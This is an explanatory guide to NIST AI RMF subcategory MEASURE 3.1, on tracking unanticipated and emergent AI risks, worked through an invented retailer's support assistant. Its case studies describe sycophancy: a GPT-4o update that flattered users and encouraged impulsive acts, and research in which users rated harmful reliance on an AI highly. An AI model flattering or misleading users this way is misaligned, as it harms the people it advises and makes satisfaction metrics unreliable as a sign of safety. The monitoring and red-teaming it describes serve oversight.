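# Tracking unanticipated and emergent AI risks: MEASURE 3.1 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

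## What MEASURE 3.1 asks for and what force it has

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 26 January 2023 it released the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI systems. Congress had directed the work in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Before the release, NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and applies to any sector and any use of AI. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear.

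The working part of the framework is the Core, a set of tables listing outcomes an organisation should reach, grouped under four functions. Govern covers the policies, responsibilities and habits on which everything else depends. Map covers working out what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and monitoring before and after launch. Manage covers deciding what to do about the risks and then doing it. Each function is divided into categories and each category into numbered subcategories, 72 in all. MEASURE 3.1 is one of the 22 under Measure. NIST also runs an online companion, the Playbook, with suggested actions and documentation questions for every subcategory.

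### The wording

MEASURE 3.1 is a single sentence in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). To meet it, an organisation needs approaches, personnel and documentation that let it "regularly identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks". It should base this work on factors "such as" how the system was meant to perform and how it actually performs in use.

MEASURE 3.1 first lists approaches, personnel and documentation. Approaches are methods. The sentence doesn't specify any, but the Playbook suggests some, such as comparing a system's risks with those of a simpler model or of human staff. Personnel means that someone is responsible for finding and tracking risks. A dashboard that nobody watches is an approach without personnel. If an engineer reads the complaints every Friday but writes nothing down, the organisation has personnel but no documentation, and it starts again from nothing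 when that engineer leaves. The Playbook's entry for the subcategory, in NIST's *Measure*, lists documentation with resources and training as support for the people who investigate errors and incidents, so the records are for investigators to use as well as for auditors to inspect.

MEASURE 3.1 sets no interval for "regularly". Under GOVERN 1.5, the organisation decides how often to hold its periodic reviews. For several neighbouring subcategories, NIST only asks how often someone should check that the AI is still accurate and unbiased, given its purpose. A payment-fraud model and a tool that sorts archived letters should be checked at different intervals. An assessor can check that the organisation chose an interval, had a reason for it and kept to it, but NIST gives no figure for judging the interval itself.

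"Identify and track" describes two jobs. Identifying a risk means adding it to the organisation's risk register, a running list of known risks with an owner, a measure and a status for each. Tracking means following the risks already on the register. A team can track risks very well without ever identifying new ones, and its reports will look fine for as long as the register happens to be complete.

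Comparing intended with actual performance requires two sets of records. Intended performance must be written down before launch, and other subcategories supply this record: MAP 1.1 covers the system's purposes and the settings in which people will use it, MAP 3.3 covers the scope of the application, and MEASURE 2.3 covers performance under conditions like those of real use. Actual performance comes from post-deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial working use. NIST wants both because risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that appear in operation, and measurements early in a system's life may differ from later ones.

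The words "such as" matter too, because performance figures can miss risks. NIST defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and an accuracy figure measures neither. Suppose a utility company's chatbot answers 95% of billing questions correctly, as planned, but a few hundred customers have started asking it how to handle their debts. Actual performance matches intended performance, yet the company has a new risk. That risk would show up in conversation logs or complaints, which the open wording of MEASURE 3.1 allows an organisation to count as evidence but does not oblige it to collect.

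### Unanticipated and emergent risks

NIST defines neither "unanticipated" nor "emergent" in the Core or in the Playbook entry, so each organisation has to define them for itself. It could call a risk unanticipated if it was not on the organisation's list of risks when the system went live, and emergent if it arises or changes through use, updates, or contact with people and other systems. Under these definitions, the organisation may or may not have anticipated an emergent risk.

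A risk can be unanticipated, emergent or both. Suppose a tool that ranks job applications misreads any CV laid out in two columns and ranks those applicants near the bottom. That risk is unanticipated if nobody thought to test for page layout, but it isn't emergent, because the fault was there at launch. A bank's model for flagging fraudulent payments could pose an emergent risk that any competent team would have listed before launch: fraudsters learn what it catches and change their habits, so it misses a little more each month. Some risks are both. For example, doctors may check an AI summary of a patient's notes carefully in the first month and hardly at all by the sixth, in a hospital where no one had considered that possibility.

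NIST uses these terms more loosely. Twice in the Core, it refers to "existing and emergent" risks without mentioning unanticipated ones. The word "unanticipated" appears in only one other subcategory, MAP 5.2, which is about feedback on a system's impacts. The drafters may have thought "emergent" covered most of these risks and added "unanticipated" to be safe. In a short passage on emergent risks in the opening part of the framework, NIST advises organisations to identify and track them and consider techniques for measuring them. It again doesn't define the term, but it says such risks can arise from the interplay between the technology and how people use it, who operates it and which other AI systems it interacts with. Some may be latent and increase as the system adapts.

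Rerunning the launch tests every month will catch the fraud model's decline, but no number of reruns will catch the fault with two-column CVs, because none of the tests covers layout. Finding that fault takes a different method. The organisation also cannot budget for such a risk in the usual way, because nobody can estimate the probability or severity of something nobody has thought of.

### A heading narrower than the item

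MEASURE 3.1 belongs to a category, MEASURE 3, that calls for mechanisms "for tracking identified AI risks over time". Read literally, the category covers only risks the organisation already knows about, while MEASURE 3.1 also covers unanticipated and emergent ones. The two can be reconciled if a risk counts as "identified" once somebody finds it, and tracking starts then. But finding the risk would still fall outside the category, even though MEASURE 3.1 asks organisations to "identify" risks as well as track them.

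The rest of the Measure function favours the narrow reading. MEASURE 1.1 is about choosing metrics for the risks that the organisation listed under Map. Eight of the thirteen subcategories in MEASURE 2 contain the phrase "as identified in the map function". An organisation that follows these subcategories will measure the risks it listed at the start. MEASURE 3.1 is where NIST most plainly requires looking beyond that list, so the wider reading seems better. Without it, the words "unanticipated" and "identify" would add almost nothing to the subcategory.

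An assessor who works from the heading will ask to see the risk register and check that each entry is up to date. One who works from the subcategory will also ask how the most recent entries got there, and whether any of them came from watching the system in use.

### The gap in the Generative AI Profile

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, code and the like. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) shares its main title with the framework and is known by its subtitle, the Generative AI Profile. A profile applies the framework's functions and subcategories to one technology or setting, and this one has tables of suggested actions, each with a code number. It has no table for MEASURE 3.1, even though people find many unexpected uses for chatbots; the tables go from MEASURE 2.13 straight to MEASURE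 3.2.

The profile has six actions under MEASURE 3. The one for MEASURE 3.2, which covers risks that are hard to measure, is to set up processes for identifying emergent risks, including by consulting people outside the organisation. The other five are for MEASURE 3.3, which covers feedback from users and affected communities. They mostly concern the social effects of AI-made content and its provenance (records of where it came from). They include assessing how such content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups, studying how users perceive it, and collecting structured feedback from operators and the public.

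The omission probably reflects how NIST produced the profile. Its working group covered only governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST explains that the suggested actions mainly address those subjects and that later revisions will add subcategories. Nothing in this implies that MEASURE 3.1 does not apply to generative AI. NIST acknowledges that some generative AI risks are unknown, and therefore hard to scope or evaluate, but restricts the profile to risks for which empirical evidence already existed. It also warns that current tests may not carry over from the laboratory to the real world, which is a good reason to monitor systems in use.

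A team responsible for a generative system can use actions listed elsewhere in the profile that serve much of the purpose of MEASURE 3.1. NIST suggests evaluating the system in real-world scenarios to find problems that controlled testing might miss (MEASURE 4.2). It also suggests checking whether the organisation's procedures for post-deployment monitoring work, and using active learning, a technique in which software picks out the most informative cases for people to label, to find unexpected outputs (MANAGE 4.1).

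### What force it has

MEASURE 3.1 is not binding by itself. NIST lets organisations choose among the categories and subcategories according to their resources and capabilities, so a company can truthfully say that it uses the AI RMF even if it has nothing in place for this subcategory. The suggested actions in the Playbook have even less force. NIST describes the Playbook on its front page as "neither a checklist nor set of steps" and invites organisations to use as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them. An assessor therefore can't treat a skipped action as a failure, or the completion of every action as proof that the organisation has reached the outcome.

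Any binding force has to come from outside the framework, such as from a contract in which a supplier promises to follow it or from a company's own policy. State law is another possible source. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The Profile has no actions under MEASURE 3.1, but an internal review that finds problems nobody had reported is very close to what MEASURE 3.1 describes.

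Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, went further by tying a legal defence to the AI RMF itself. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and cured a violation and otherwise complied with the framework or an equivalent. In 2025 the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 to leave time for changes, so an organisation that plans to rely on this defence would need to check the current statute.

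### The revision under way

The text of MEASURE 3.1 may change. The White House told NIST to revise the framework in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The changes include removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a revised AI RMF as future work. NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still had a notice in June that revision was in progress, and the Core and Playbook pages had similar notices in August. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 1.0 remains current.

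MEASURE 3.1 doesn't mention any of the three subjects in the White House instruction, so the revision could leave its wording unchanged. NIST might still renumber the subcategories or rewrite more than the Action Plan required, so it is safer for a policy or contract that cites MEASURE 3.1 to cite the framework version too. NIST had planned to update the Playbook about twice a year, but now intends to update it after revising the framework.

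Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, federal agencies have written "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". NIST (2026) used the new term when it announced a draft report on attacks against "SI systems", and OCC (2026), the regulator of national banks, used it in a framework for examiners that covers everyday uses such as credit decisions and customer service. The AI RMF has kept its name so far, even in the menu of NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017). New guidance relevant to MEASURE 3.1 may well use the new term. In November 2026, for example, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on handling cyberattacks, malfunctions and unintended actions, and listed monitoring and evidence collection among the further work.

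## Carrying out the Playbook's actions, with a worked example

The Playbook lists six actions for MEASURE 3.1. NIST describes most of them in one sentence each, without sample sizes, thresholds or job titles, so each organisation has to supply those itself.

The online retailer in this example and all its figures are invented. The retailer has a customer-support assistant that handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. Software picks 3,000 of them at random, and human reviewers check the assistant's answers against the retailer's policies. In the latest month, 45 of the 3,000 contained a wrong answer about refunds.

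NIST doesn't assign the six actions to anyone. The retailer might divide them like this:

| Action | Record it should leave | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the system's risks with a baseline | Dated note of each baseline, its source, and what happens if the assistant does worse | Product manager for the assistant |
| Compare feedback with internal measures | Monthly sheet with complaints and review findings side by side, and a reason for each mismatch | Customer research analyst |
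| Assess whether the metrics can pick up emergent risks | List of recent problems and how each one first came to light | Risk manager outside the product team |
| Measure response times and quality | Incident log with a time for each stage and the result of a later re-check | Quality assurance lead |
| Ask support staff what information they lack | List of cases they couldn't resolve, what was missing, and the engineers' reply | Support team leader |
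| Ask incident responders about staffing and resources | Their answers, the size of the backlog, and management's decision | Executive who controls the budget |

### Choosing a baseline

The 45 errors in 3,000 conversations are an error rate of 1.5%. Another random sample of that size would have produced a slightly different count, so the rate needs a margin for sampling error. The usual 95% interval for a rate p in a sample of n is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is about 1.1% to 1.9%, or roughly 11,000 to 19,000 wrong refund answers a month.

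The assistant got 1.0% wrong in tests before launch. It is now doing worse, and an unlucky sample is unlikely to be the reason, because the whole interval lies above 1.0%. But it is still doing better than the retailer's human staff, who get 2.0% wrong. NIST suggests comparing a system with a simpler or traditional model, human performance or another manual benchmark, and doesn't rank these comparisons.

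The launch figure helps show that something has changed, and the staff figure helps the retailer decide whether to hand refund questions back to people. The retailer could use both if it decides in advance what to do when the rate exceeds each one. It might investigate if the rate is clearly above 1.0%, and take the assistant off refunds if the rate is clearly above 2.0%. Without such a rule, a manager can justify keeping the assistant by quoting the staff figure, and an engineer can justify rebuilding it by quoting the launch figure.

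Suppose the simpler system is the retailer's old menu of fixed replies, which gave a wrong refund answer in only 0.4% of conversations because it passed every difficult case to staff. A fair test would then compare the assistant with the menu and staff combined.

Two mistakes can invalidate the comparison between the assistant and the staff. The first is treating the baseline as exact. If the 2.0% for staff came from 10 errors in 500 conversations, its interval runs from about 0.8% to 3.2%, and the retailer can't yet say that the assistant beats its staff. The second is mixing denominators. If only 600 of the 3,000 sampled conversations were about refunds, the assistant got 7.5% of those wrong. If the staff figure is also a share of refund conversations only, the assistant's error rate is nearly four times the staff's.

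The comparison should cover severity as well as error rates. A clerk who wrongly grants a $20 refund costs the shop $20, but an assistant that misreads one clause of the policy may wrongly refuse thousands of customers in a month.

The previous period's rate is another easy baseline, and it can be hard to improve on. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways by having it answer real conversations from earlier models. They compared this with assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Their method did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. They also found that rates often moved more during a single model's time in service than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain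 some of that. The retailer would do better to use several past months as its baseline than the last month alone.

### Comparing complaints with the review

The review implies about 15,000 wrong refund answers a month. Suppose the retailer receives 60 complaints about them. The analyst has to explain the gap. Customers may not have realised the answer was wrong, or may not have known where to report it.

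A lack of complaints is reassuring only if people know about the complaints channel and use it. Under MEASURE 3.3, NIST suggests measuring how many people give feedback and how many know they can. The retailer could survey a random sample of a few hundred customers and contact the 45 who the reviewers found had received wrong answers. If most of the 45 noticed the error and none knew how to report it, the lack of complaints reflects a problem with the channel. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries: a city where 99% of people report no burglaries is probably safer than one where only 10% have answered.

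The retailer also shouldn't treat 60 complaints in a million conversations as an error rate of 0.006%. Similarly, regulatory guidance on drugs advises against using voluntary reports from doctors and patients to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Complaints are useful mainly for their content. Suppose 12 customers complain that the assistant told them to post back phones with swollen batteries, which are a fire hazard. The reviewers had read a few similar conversations and marked them correct, because customers are supposed to return faulty goods under the refund policy. The complaints can therefore justify a new entry in the risk register even though the review found no problem. The retailer has to decide how many complaints are enough to start an inquiry, and one should be enough if the problem could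 cause a fire.

### Testing the metrics themselves

For the third action, the risk manager can start with the problems that came to light in the past year, whatever their source, and note which metric, if any, moved first. If the dashboard revealed two of seven problems and customers or journalists found the rest, the metrics are poor at detecting emergent risks. This test covers only problems that somebody eventually found, but it shows where the current metrics failed.

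Satisfaction scores deserve particular suspicion because they can rise with a harmful behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout.

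Ratings from another company's users follow a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations in which someone might form false beliefs, hand over a moral judgement or hand over a personal decision. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell well below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or judgement against their own values, often expressing regret, but stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Even so, the results are a good reason not to count high satisfaction as evidence of safety.

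At the retailer, this could happen if the assistant began promising refunds that the policy doesn't allow. Customers would leave the chat pleased, then learn two weeks later that no refund was coming. To detect this, the analyst can compare satisfaction in conversations the reviewers marked right with satisfaction in those they marked wrong, and can ask a sample of customers for a second rating once their refund is due.

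The retailer also has to decide what to do when an experienced reviewer is uneasy but the metrics look fine. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative signals, even when test results are good. A smaller organisation can at least name someone who may order a closer look without quantitative evidence.

### What a clean sample can hide

Suppose that in the same 3,000 conversations, reviewers found no case of the assistant giving one customer's address to another. By the "rule of three", if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 conversations. The sample is therefore compatible with up to 1,000 such disclosures a month, and a report to the board would be more accurate if it gave this upper bound instead of a rate of zero.

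To derive the rule, let p be the true rate. The chance that one random conversation contains no disclosure is 1 − p, so the chance that 3,000 contain none is (1 − p)^3000. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, since a clean sample would be less likely at any higher rate. Taking logarithms gives 3,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/3,000.

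Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. They said it was valid for samples of more than 30.

The sample gives much weaker assurance about small groups of customers. If 150 of the 3,000 conversations were in Spanish, a clean record among them would put the bound for Spanish speakers at 3/150, or 2%. Lowering the overall bound to 100 cases a month would take about 30,000 reviews, and lowering it to 10 would take more than 250,000. The retailer could pool a year's samples, but only if the rate stayed the same, and an update to the assistant in June would undermine that assumption.

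The rule also applies only to conversations that could have been sampled. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files from their ChatGPT data, and note that their rates best represent the remaining traffic. If the retailer's software skips conversations in which a customer uploads a photo, a clean sample gives no assurance about those conversations.

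The rule's most important limit is that it applies only to harms that reviewers would recognise. The reviewers recorded no dangerous advice about batteries because they thought the advice was correct. Reading ten times as many conversations in the same way would have lowered the bound without improving safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long.

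The retailer can measure how often its reviewers catch a known harm by slipping conversations that contain it into their queue. If they catch only half, each review counts for half as much, and the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 cases a month. If they would never catch the harm, their reviews put no bound on how common it is.

The same assumption about recognition weakens a far larger sample. Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's traffic and calculated that they could detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in at least 0.003% of them. At the retailer's volume, that would still be about 30 conversations a month. The rule of three would have given a much lower figure, about 0.0004%, but they wanted at least ten examples of each new kind and allowed for as many as ten new kinds at once. They also assumed that their automated audit would notice anything that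 appeared ten times.

When a harm is known but rare, reviewers can search more efficiently by looking where it is likely to occur. Suppose 20,000 of the retailer's conversations each month involve a change of address. If reviewers read a random 2,000 of them and find no disclosure, the upper bound for that group is 3/2,000 of conversations, or 30 a month. Reviewers would still need the general sample to find disclosures in other conversations.

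Researchers have developed more elaborate methods for the same problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that some prompts produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts. It estimates such rates by steering a model towards harmful answers and applying standard statistics for rare events. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test query is to produce a bad result, then uses the worst queries to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. With both methods, someone must specify the harm first.

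### Timing the response and checking its quality

Before measuring response times, the retailer must decide which events mark the start and end of a response. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update could be timed in several ways. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. A single "time to fix" would not show that it took two days to recognise the problem.

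Logging a time for each stage avoids this. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a public-agency template based partly on the AI RMF, divides incident response into preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and post-incident activity. The retailer could record when each incident moves from detection to containment and then to recovery.

The retailer must also decide what counts as fixed. Staff can correct the refund of each customer who complains, but with 60 complaints and about 15,000 errors a month, nearly all affected customers would still have a wrong answer. A better standard is that engineers have removed the cause and someone has looked for the other affected customers.

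Response times can also improve because staff close tickets early. Suppose the retailer sets a 12-hour target and the typical time to close a ticket falls from 30 hours to 11. If the share of tickets that customers reopen rises from 6% to 19% over the same period, staff are probably closing them too soon. Some customers give up without reopening their tickets, so the quality assurance lead should also check a random hundred closed tickets to see whether each customer got the right refund.

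The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had comparable problems with its phone lines. It reported an average wait of three minutes in the 2024 filing season, but its inspector general, known as TIGTA, found that figure inaccurate (Bramwell, 2025, *IRS Didn't Accurately Report Wait Times for Taxpayers Calling for Help*). FEDweek, a news service for federal employees, described an audit that followed complaints about IRS staff, including that they disconnected calls instead of answering questions. Disconnected calls can make the average call length look better because they are short.

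### Asking the people who deal with errors

Support staff often know that an answer was wrong but can't find out why. At the retailer, they can read the conversation, but they can't see which policy page the assistant consulted or which version of the assistant was running. So they can't tell whether the page was out of date or the assistant misread a correct page, and the two problems need different fixes. NIST suggests asking these staff to describe cases where the explanations they had were not enough, and to say which logs would help them trace an error.

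Microsoft warns in its guidance on responding to AI incidents that ordinary security monitoring doesn't capture odd patterns in a system's output or unexpected behaviour after an update, and that privacy settings reduce the evidence further. The retailer has to weigh that evidence against its customers' privacy. If it deletes conversations after 30 days and customers typically discover a refund problem after 45, the conversations will usually be gone before anyone investigates. It could keep conversations longer, or it could keep only the version number and the policy page for each answer, which would help with many refund errors and expose much less about the customer.

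The last action is to ask incident responders whether they have enough people and resources. Someone other than their manager should ask, because few people like to tell a boss that they can't cope. The answers should also be checked against the backlog and the overtime records. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a more direct test, a 60-minute role-play in which participants handle the failure of a fictional AI system. An exercise like this might reveal that nobody on the night shift can switch off refund answers without a vice-president's approval. One documentation question in NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's volume on responding to risks, is whether the organisation has a way to evaluate if its teams are "empowered and resourced" to do the work, which includes authority as well as money.

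At three minutes each, 3,000 reviews take 150 hours, about one full-time job. The 30,000 reviews needed for a bound of 100 cases a month would take ten people. If management decides against hiring them, it is accepting the remaining risk, and the record should include that decision and who made it. Targets should also change with staffing. TIGTA's *Controls Should Be Strengthened to Ensure Timely Resolution of Information Technology Incident* (2019) recommended that the IRS renegotiate its service levels for computer problems to match the resources it had.

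### What an assessor should ask to see

NIST's four documentation questions for MEASURE 3.1 cover a risk management system, opportunities for feedback, performance metrics and the quality of those metrics. None mentions baselines, response times or unanticipated risks, so an organisation could answer all four and still have skipped most of the six actions. An assessor can start from each question and ask for specific evidence.

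The first is whether the organisation has a risk management system for deploying the AI that covers matters such as personnel risk and changes in commercial objectives. The assessor should ask for the risk register and check it against a recent business change. If the retailer cut its refund period from 60 days to 30 in March, the entry on wrong refund answers should have a review date soon afterwards. If two incident responders left in May, there should be a note on who took over their work.

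The second question is how far users and other affected people can test the system and give feedback. To answer it, the assessor can try to report a wrong answer as a customer would and time how long it takes to find the form. The survey of customers' awareness is also relevant, as is any channel for people who never used the assistant but were affected by it, such as someone whose address it gave to a stranger.

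For the third question, on metrics and error logging, a good test is for the assessor to follow one of the 45 wrong answers through the records. These should include the conversation, the reviewer's verdict, the version of the assistant, a ticket, a repair and a later check that the repair worked. The assessor should then do the same with the battery complaints, which started outside the review. If the records stop at the complaints inbox, the retailer has no way of acting on the unanticipated risks it hears about.

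The fourth question is how accurate and useful the metrics are. The assessor should ask how the software draws the sample and which conversations it leaves out. Every rate should come with an interval, and every zero with an upper bound. The best evidence of the reviewers' accuracy is how often they catch known bad conversations slipped into the queue. To judge usefulness, the assessor can ask for one decision that changed because of a metric.

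The assessor should also check the date on the baseline note. If the retailer chose human staff as its standard before the assistant launched, comparing the assistant's 1.5% with the staff's 2.0% is fair. If it chose that standard the week after the review found 1.5%, the assessor should ask what the previous standard was.

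## How the framework deals with risks nobody listed

Taken literally, the requirement in MEASURE 3.1 to track unanticipated risks looks impossible to meet, because an organisation can't track a risk it has never thought of. Nobody is responsible for such a risk or measures it, and tests will catch it only by luck.

An organisation can track evidence that might be the first sign of a risk nobody listed, such as complaints that fit no existing category, successful appeals and odd cases that staff mention in passing. It can also decide in advance who will investigate this evidence and who may switch the system off. NIST covers this work in a short passage on emergent risks and in four subcategories besides MEASURE 3.1.

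### Where NIST puts the work

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) covers emergent risks in two sentences, as one item in a list of reasons why AI risks are hard to measure. The only method NIST names there is impact assessment, in which a team works out whom a system could harm and how. That helps with risks the team can imagine. For risks it can't, NIST makes a more useful remark just before the list, that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. A team with a worrying report and no metric for it therefore shouldn't enter the risk in its register as "low".

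MEASURE 3.2 covers risks that current techniques measure badly or not at all. NIST suggests recourse mechanisms (ways to get a faulty output corrected), bug bounties, human-centred design, research into how people use the system, and involving the people it affects. Most of these let someone other than the developer decide what counts as a problem.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find faults. One of NIST's examples is Twitter's 2021 contest to find faults in the algorithm that cropped photos for previews. Twitter had already studied the algorithm for bias by race and gender. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the algorithm also favoured younger and slimmer ones. Bounties work less well for faults that outsiders can't reproduce, and a strict list of eligible faults will discourage people from reporting anything else.

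NIST also suggests recording how often these risks occur and how severe they are, to inform decisions such as whether to release the next version. These risks are by definition hard to measure, so a rough range with its reasoning is probably the best a team can do, for example "5 to 50 cases a month, because we had five complaints and most people don't complain".

MEASURE 3.3 is about letting users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. Developers can't see many of a system's effects, and the people it harms may never have used it. Appeals are especially informative because each one ends in a decision about whether the outcome should stand. NIST suggests analysing their type, rate and results. Suppose an employer uses AI to approve leave, and managers overturn 5% of appealed refusals overall but 40% of those from night-shift workers. The system is probably handling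 night shifts wrongly, even if nobody thought to test for that.

MANAGE 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. An organisation can write these procedures before it knows what the risk is, just as one evacuation plan can serve for both a fire and a gas leak. NIST suggests checking that staff can deactivate the system, and retiring any system whose risks exceed what the organisation will accept. MANAGE 2.4 adds backup systems, preserved evidence and criteria for switching the system back on.

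MANAGE 4.1 requires the organisation to carry out a monitoring plan that covers user input, appeals, incident response and changes to the system. NIST's suggestions include red-teaming the system (deliberately trying to make it misbehave) on a fixed schedule. An assessor should check whether the plan has any source of information besides the metrics chosen before launch.

### One risk from first signal to response

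A hypothetical housing association uses AI to rank tenants' repair requests by urgency. A plumber tells the dispatcher that the last three "floods" she was sent to were dripping taps. The dispatcher logs the remark under "other", a category for reports that match no known risk. If the log had listed only known risks, the dispatcher would have had nowhere to record it.

The risk manager reads the "other" category every Monday. She pulls 50 recent emergency jobs and finds that 14 were minor, compared with 4 in a sample of 50 from the system's first month. Many of the 14 requests mention "water near the sockets". She rings a few of the tenants and learns that neighbours have been sharing the wording that gets a plumber the same day.

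Some visits are wasted, and tenants who don't know the wording now wait longer. Her entry in the risk register reads, "Tenants learn which words raise priority, and those who describe a serious leak plainly are left waiting." If she had called the problem "falling accuracy", the engineers might have retrained the model on newer requests, and tenants would have found new wording.

She chooses to track both the share of emergency jobs that plumbers mark as minor on arrival and the average wait for leaks that turn out to be serious. The second measure requires plumbers to record severity at every visit, including the low-priority ones.

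For now, a dispatcher phones tenants before sending anyone to an emergency leak. In May the association replaces the free-text box with questions, such as whether water is coming through a ceiling. By July plumbers are marking 5 jobs in 50 as minor. The entry stays open because tenants can learn the new form too. The manager also warns two other associations that use the same software, as NIST suggests under MANAGE 4.1.

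### Clustering real conversations

A person can read 50 repair requests but not a million conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in December 2024, summarises large numbers of conversations without showing analysts the originals. It works in five steps:

1. An AI model writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that lie close together.
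3. A model reads a sample from each group and gives the group a title and description.
4. The software drops groups that come from too few people, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. The software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, which analysts browse for anything unexpected.

Clio can be run without first naming a risk to look for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each conversation looked harmless by itself, and the pattern was visible only across accounts. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

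The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also hides any harm that has so far reached only a few people. In 2025, Google researchers published a similar tool called Urania. It uses differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the results. A stricter limit makes small groups even harder to see.

If the summaries describe only what customers asked for, a clustering tool will group wrong answers about refunds with right ones. A team could ask for summaries of how the assistant answered or how the customer reacted, but that requires some idea of where to look. Many harms also occur after the conversation ends, so the tool may show that people are asking for medical advice but not whether they followed it.

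### Tests built from real traffic

Once a team has found a problem in real conversations, it can use those conversations to test the next version. OpenAI does this with "production benchmarks", difficult cases that its existing models handled badly. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the models it put into ChatGPT that August, explains that the company's older tests had become too easy to show progress. Another test uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer such errors on them than GPT-5.5 Instant.

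This kind of test can't show how common a failure is, because the team chose the cases for their difficulty. The user-flagged test also leaves out errors that users believed. A fixed set of old conversations can't show how people would have replied to a new model's answers. OpenAI partly deals with this by having software play a difficult user over a long exchange.

Bad scores need checking as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, its safety report on the model, reports that GPT-5.5 scored lower on hateful content than its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

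OpenAI also simulates deployment before release, as Williams and colleagues did with chats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol had. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A sample of past work also can't include uses that begin after release.

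### Learning from other people's incidents

A harm that one organisation hasn't thought of may already have happened elsewhere. NIST suggests sharing errors and near-misses with incident databases and with organisations that run similar systems. Its references include two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository.

A database helps an organisation discover risks only if someone regularly reads the new entries and asks whether the organisation's own system could do the same. In February 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Any company with a support chatbot could then have spent an hour asking it about refund deadlines and exceptions. Whoever reads the entries should record the result even when the system passes, so that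 someone can repeat the check after an update.

Public databases rely heavily on news coverage, so they over-represent harms that are visible and newsworthy. Like the retailer's complaints, they are better for collecting kinds of failure than for estimating how often failures occur.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows that tests can miss a risk even when staff have discussed it. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

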